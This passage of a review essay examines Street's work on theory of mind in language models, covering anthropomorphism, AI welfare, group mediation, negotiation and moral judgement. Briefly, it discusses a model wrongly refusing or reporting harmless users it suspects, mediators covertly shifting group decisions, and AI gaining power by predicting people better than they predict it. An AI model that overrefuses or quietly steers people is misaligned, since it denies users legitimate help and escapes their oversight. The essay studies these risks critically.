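Street suspects that theory of mind contributes to this through what she calls mutual theory of mind, in which the person and the AI system each attribute mental states to the other. A user who thinks "the chatbot knows I'm sad" is already attributing a mental state to the chatbot. Each perceptive remark the chatbot makes about the user's feelings would then encourage the user to see it as having a mind.

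This works better for beliefs than for consciousness. A chess player can say the computer "thinks" she is about to attack without supposing that it experiences anything. The survey figure is about experience, and it does not show whether respondents felt ChatGPT understood them or were just impressed by its fluency. Street says only that the link seems likely, and she lists it as a question for research.

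Street also sees a possible benefit in anthropomorphism, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as having beliefs, desires and intentions. According to Dennett, this is justified to the extent that it helps people explain and predict what the system does. A user who assumes that a chatbot "wants" to be helpful may correctly predict that it will attempt an answer even when it has little relevant information.

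The benefit disappears when the predictions are wrong, and Street thinks they often will be because LLMs are so unlike people. For example, GPT-4o judged the shopper with the mouldy crisps harshly, but a person who understood that she didn't know about the mould would have judged her more fairly. Street adds that users may spend money, time and emotional energy on caring for a companion that has no use for them.

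Developers can try to discourage anthropomorphism by training models not to claim feelings or consciousness. Because people use theory of mind on themselves as well as on others, such training might also damage a model's ability to understand users. Kim and colleagues tested this in three small models, one Llama 3 and two Gemma 2. When they removed the effect of safety training, the models attributed more consciousness and sentience to themselves and rated the minds of chatbots about 2.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' scores on three sets of theory-of-mind questions, including the one from Street's higher-order study, did not change significantly.

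This suggests that developers can reduce a model's claims to have a mind without making it worse at inferring what others think and feel. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one of the three scores fell by about 4 points, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and much larger models might behave differently. Kim and colleagues also gave the models no character to play, whereas a companion chatbot usually has one.

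The experiment measured what models attribute to themselves and to other things, not what users attribute to models, so it has little bearing on Street's argument about mutual theory of mind. A chatbot that never claims to be conscious can still detect that a user is sad, and Street argues that this alone encourages the user to see a mind in it.

### Moral status

Street worries that, in the long term, people will come to regard LLMs as moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. Society might then give LLMs welfare and legal protections at the expense of others with stronger claims, such as animals.

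She takes a more open position in a 2026 book on AI welfare written with Geoff Keeling, who also worked on the Kim study. Keeling and Street still put the probability that current LLMs have welfare close to zero. But they also give weight to the opposite mistake, because failing to recognise welfare in an AI system that had it could lead to suffering on a large scale. They also question whether concern for AI would have to come at the expense of animals, since a 2019 study found that people who support human rights tend to support animal rights too.

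The book is also less dismissive of anthropomorphism. Keeling and Street agree that nobody should take a chatbot's apparent feelings at face value, but they argue that the human habit of seeing minds everywhere weakens this evidence without making it worthless. They want researchers to check a model's behaviour against its internal workings, much as animal welfare scientists compare behaviour with anatomy.

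Safety training may also disadvantage animals by leading models to attribute less of a mind to them. The safety-trained models that Kim and colleagues tested attributed less of a mind to animals than a sample of 500 people in the US did. Removing the effect of the training raised the models' ratings, though not to the human level.

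## Groups: conflicting values, competition and moral judgement

An assistant can serve one user well and still harm other people, and several users may want incompatible things. Collective alignment means alignment with the values of a group or society whose members may disagree. Street suggests that theory of mind could help achieve it, both when developers train a model and when groups use it.

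During training, it could help a model interpret abstract principles. Street's example is Anthropic's early constitution for its chatbot Claude, a list of principles that included choosing the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The model judged how well its own answers followed the principles, and Anthropic used those judgements to fine-tune it. (Anthropic has since replaced the list with a much longer document explaining how Claude should act and why.)

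It is hard to tell which of two answers better encourages brotherhood. Street proposes that a model could predict how each answer would affect the thoughts and feelings of everyone involved, then weigh the effects. If a user asks how to deal with a noisy neighbour, for example, the model could predict how the neighbour would react to a complaint.

But accurately predicting how answers affect people is not enough to determine how a model should combine their interests. In an invented example, not from Street's paper, a model must choose between two answers that affect three people. Answer A benefits each person by 1, while answer B benefits Ana by 5 and the other two by 0. A helps more people, but B gives the larger total, 5 compared with 3. Even with perfect predictions, the model would need a rule for choosing between them. Street's wording leaves the rule open, since she imagines encouraging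 brotherhood "for the maximum number of parties or to the maximum degree".

### Arbitrating between users

Theory of mind could also help a model manage conflicts as they happen. Street imagines an assistant for people writing a document together. It might suggest that one writer make a comment more conciliatory because of how the others see it. An assistant in a business negotiation might advise when to raise a contentious point, and with whom. Both assistants would need higher orders of intentionality, because they have to track what people think about each other's thoughts.

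Street raises several objections to her own proposal. Errors become more likely as the situation gets more complex. For example, if an assistant reads each of ten co-writers correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read all ten correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Users may also feel that the assistant has too much influence over their relationships. An assistant that works for the good of the group will also leave some members worse off than an assistant working only for them would.

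Finally, she objects that nobody can easily check whether the arbitration helped. Suppose the assistant softens a comment because it infers that Ben feels insulted. If it never states this inference, Ben cannot correct it, and the group has no record to help them judge whether the advice was fair.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, shows how prediction and arbitration can be combined. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people and published the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, five months after Street's paper.

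Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how much each person would agree with each draft. The system uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each person, then combines the rankings with a ranked-choice voting rule. The group then criticises the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

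Predicting whether someone will like a statement is a narrow form of the inference Street has in mind. The voting rule is a separate component, so its designers have to choose openly how to combine people's interests. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the alternatives. A predecessor of the system tried a range of rules, from a utilitarian one that counts everyone's preferences equally to a Rawlsian one that considers only the most dissatisfied person. In the example above, adding up the benefits favours answer B, while the Rawlsian rule favours A.

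The 2026 paper warns that comparing the strength of people's preferences is questionable and may reward exaggeration. If answer B really benefited Ana by only 2, A would have the larger total, but she could still get B by claiming 5. Rankings prevent this because they record only that she prefers B, but they also ignore how strong her preference is when she reports it truthfully.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, a modest lead, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement also fell in the AI-mediated discussions but not in the unmediated ones. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

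The 2026 paper also proposes showing people the system's predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. This would largely meet Street's objection about unstated inferences. These corrections might matter most for people who write in non-standard English, since language models may predict their preferences less accurately.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic criticism by Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, which Habermas did not think should be structured around reaching consensus. A group can agree on a statement because it is bland, and sometimes a clear account of the disagreement would be more useful.

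### AI mediators in live discussions

The Habermas Machine's users never talk to each other directly. Newer experiments put an LLM into a live conversation, which is closer to what Street describes.

The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some private information, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. An LLM summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, without knowing which candidate was best. With the LLM, 26 of 46 groups chose correctly, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, compared with 15 of 46 without it.

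However, this task had a correct answer, and everyone received a bonus if the whole group chose it. The LLM was helping people exchange information when they shared a goal, which is easier than reconciling people who want different things.

Results are less encouraging when there is no correct answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to discuss how to divide real money between charities. LLM facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. Their most common reason was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal than before.

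The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. This analysis was exploratory, so the shifts need confirming. But participants reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators influenced the result. Street expects people to object if an LLM has too much influence over their affairs. The participants seem to have welcomed the facilitator without noticing its influence, which is more worrying because they would have had no reason to complain.

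Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied an angrier situation, in which a human seller and an AI buyer argued about a refund for a basketball jersey. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. The seller's negative emotion fell after the AI mediator's messages but not significantly after the human mediators'. Another AI model rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's on anger but hardly at all on fear or sadness.

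Sellers and buyers still walked away from 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of mediator could also see how much each side cared about each issue, so the AI didn't have to infer what people wanted. That inference is the part of Street's proposal that depends most on theory of mind.

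### Cooperation and competition

Street does not assume that an LLM with theory of mind would want to help a group. She does link theory of mind to cooperation, citing evidence that humans cooperate more than other primates, which have less theory of mind, and that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops. Some economic theories of cooperation also assume that people can judge each other's intentions.

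But Street also cites studies by Sutton and colleagues, who found that children who lead bullying have better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the victims' defenders. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a child who understands what will hurt a classmate can avoid saying it or say it deliberately. Theory of mind helps with either aim, so the evidence from children is little help in predicting which aim an LLM would have.

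Street also cites simulated negotiations from *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022). She reports that reinforcement learning agents scored higher with each additional order of intentionality up to the fifth, which is not quite what the study found.

The agents were simple programs playing a board game called Colored Trails, in which players need coloured chips to reach a goal. Two traders each offer to swap chips with a third player, the responder, who accepts whichever offer helps her more or refuses both. The most basic trader learns how often the responder has accepted each offer. A trader with theory of mind predicts its rival's offer by working out what it would offer in the rival's position.

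In one of the paper's examples, a trader can gain 75 points by making an offer worth 55 to the responder, or 70 points by making one worth 60. It expects that its rival is equally likely to offer her 55 or to make an offer she will refuse. Offering 55 therefore succeeds three times out of four and earns the trader an average of 0.75 × 75 = 56.25 points. Offering 60 always succeeds and earns 70, so the trader makes the more generous offer.

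De Weerd and colleagues count orders of reasoning from zero. Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts in the world, and each higher order as reasoning about someone's reasoning, including one's own, at the order below. Street also counts the reasoner's own thought, so her number is always one higher.

| Order in de Weerd and colleagues | Orders of intentionality | Further benefit to the trader | Further benefit to the responder |
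|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Starting point | Starting point |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | Yes, if the rival has theory of mind | Yes, if the rival has theory of mind |
| 3 | 4 | Yes, if the rival has theory of mind | No |
| 4 | 5 | No significant benefit | No |

The table shows the pattern when the board and goals stayed the same. The benefits stopped at four orders of intentionality, not five, and the higher orders did not help against every rival. "Reinforcement learning" is also a loose description of agents that kept a record of accepted offers and modelled their rivals explicitly.

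Street's summary also leaves out the study's main finding, that the benefit of theory of mind depended on how predictable the game was. When every game used the same board and goals, a trader with no theory of mind gained about 15 points against a rival like itself, and one with first-order theory of mind gained 16.8. When the board, chips and goals changed every time, the basic trader gained nothing because it had no relevant experience, while the first-order trader gained 22 points against it.

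The results also suggest that theory of mind may not give an agent a competitive advantage when its rival has it too. In the unchanging game, giving both traders second-order theory of mind increased the total gain, but the increase went to the responder. The responder's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 points, while the traders' own gains fell slightly, from about 15 to 14.4, because each trader had to make better offers to compete with the other.

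### Agents trained to use theory of mind

LLMs can do something similar in conversation. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on social scenarios in which two agents have different goals. In one scenario, two friends camping in the cold have a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share.

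Hwang and colleagues first told the models to write down both agents' mental states before speaking. Llama 3.1's score for achieving goals rose from 6.11 to 6.67 out of 10, and its score for the agents' relationship rose from 0.27 to 1.20 on a scale from −5 to 5. They then had models propose several versions of the mental states and replies, simulated how each conversation would continue, and trained the models on the most successful versions. This raised Llama's goal score to 7.48 and its relationship score to 2.37.

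The improvement from training is weak evidence that theory of mind makes LLMs cooperative, because the training selected conversations by the average of both agents' goal scores and so directly rewarded helping the other side. Training that rewarded only one agent's success might have produced a harder bargainer. The improvement from instructions alone is better evidence, although another AI model scored the conversations and both agents in each one were copies of the same model.

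Training did not always benefit the trained agent. When the smallest model negotiated with a much larger untrained one, training raised the pair's average goal score from 5.28 to 5.40 but lowered the smaller model's score from 3.63 to 3.48. These differences are small and may be noise, but they illustrate why a good average is not enough for a user who wants an assistant to represent them.

### Unequal access and reasoning beyond five orders

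Street worries that people with access to a skilled LLM negotiator will gain at the expense of those who lack one because of money, politics or personal circumstances. Governments could use such systems in diplomacy, and scammers could use them to manipulate victims.

De Weerd's simulations support part of this concern. The largest gap, 22 points to nothing, appeared when only one trader had theory of mind. People without an AI assistant can still reason about others, so the gap between them and an assisted negotiator should be smaller. But a real assistant could have other advantages, such as patience and better knowledge of contract law.

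Street also worries that LLMs could reason at higher orders of theory of mind than people can follow. Most people seem to reach a limit at about five orders, so an LLM that went further might make decisions its users could not understand. GPT-4's sixth-order score in her later study is only weak evidence that LLMs can already do this.

It is also unclear how useful such reasoning would be. The fifth order of intentionality already brought no significant benefit in Colored Trails, though a dispute between six relatives might need more orders than a game with two traders, because more people's opinions of each other matter. Even then, a person could check a long chain of reasoning one step at a time if the model wrote it out, and hidden reasoning would be a problem at any order.

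Loewith and Street (2025) consider this imbalance more broadly in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*. They suggest that how well two parties predict each other helps determine what kind of relationship they have, how stable it is and who holds power in it. They map relationships between people and AI on two axes, human predictive ability and AI predictive ability. Each axis runs from simple rules to a speculative ability to read minds.

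On this view, an AI system might gain power over people without reasoning at more orders than they can, as long as it predicts them better than they predict it. This seems a better way to frame the risk than a fixed limit of five orders. It also suggests making AI systems easier for people to predict, a remedy that Street's workshop paper does not develop. The map classifies relationships, though, and does not establish that AI will overtake people.

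### Moral judgement

People usually consider what someone knew and wanted before blaming them. Street thinks an LLM that can infer these things would make moral judgements closer to human ones. It could advise a user not to hold a grudge against a friend who accidentally left them off an invitation list. She thinks such advice might particularly help people who find social situations difficult, for example because of social anxiety or autism.

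A model must infer the relevant mental state and then use it when judging someone. In the SimpleToM stories, GPT-4o usually recognised that the shopper did not know about the mouldy crisps but still judged her as if she did. A model with this fault could correctly infer that the friend made a mistake and blame them anyway.

Street also suggests that an LLM could refuse to help someone whose intentions seem harmful. One of her examples is a user who asks which knot is hardest to untie. Even a quite accurate system could wrongly suspect many people. If 10,000 people asked about the knot and ten of them intended harm, a model that judged both groups correctly 95 per cent of the time would identify nine or ten of the dangerous users, but also suspect about 500 sailors, climbers and other harmless people. These mistakes would do little damage if the model only refused to answer, but could do a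 lot if it reported people to the police.

Moral judgements can also influence what people infer about intentions. Street cites the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call an action intentional when they think its outcome is wrong. In his best-known experiment, from 2003, a company chairman approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment. He says he does not care about the environment and only wants profit. In this case, 82 per cent of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When an equally indifferent chairman approved a programme that would help the environment, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

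An LLM that learns from human writing and human ratings could plausibly acquire the same tendency. Street asks researchers to find out whether this happens. They could test it directly by giving a model pairs of stories like Knobe's that differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad, then comparing its judgements of intention.

If LLMs do show the effect, developers will have to decide whether to remove it. Keeping it would make a model's inferences more like those of its users, which would be a success on some views of alignment. But Street points out that most legal systems link intention closely to guilt. A bad outcome could then count against someone twice, because it is bad in itself and makes the act look more deliberate. If many people used the same model to assess complaints or accidents, it would repeat this bias in every case. Street therefore suggests that we may want to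 hold LLMs to a more objective standard than we hold people to.

Applying that standard is hard because philosophers disagree about whether the Knobe effect is a mistake. Knobe has argued that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand intention. If he is right, there may be no morally neutral answer to whether the chairman acted "intentionally". A model could still separately assess the questions that the word combines: whether the chairman foresaw the harm, wanted it and could have avoided it. Those answers should not change just because the outcome was bad, and a court or employer could decide how much each one matters.
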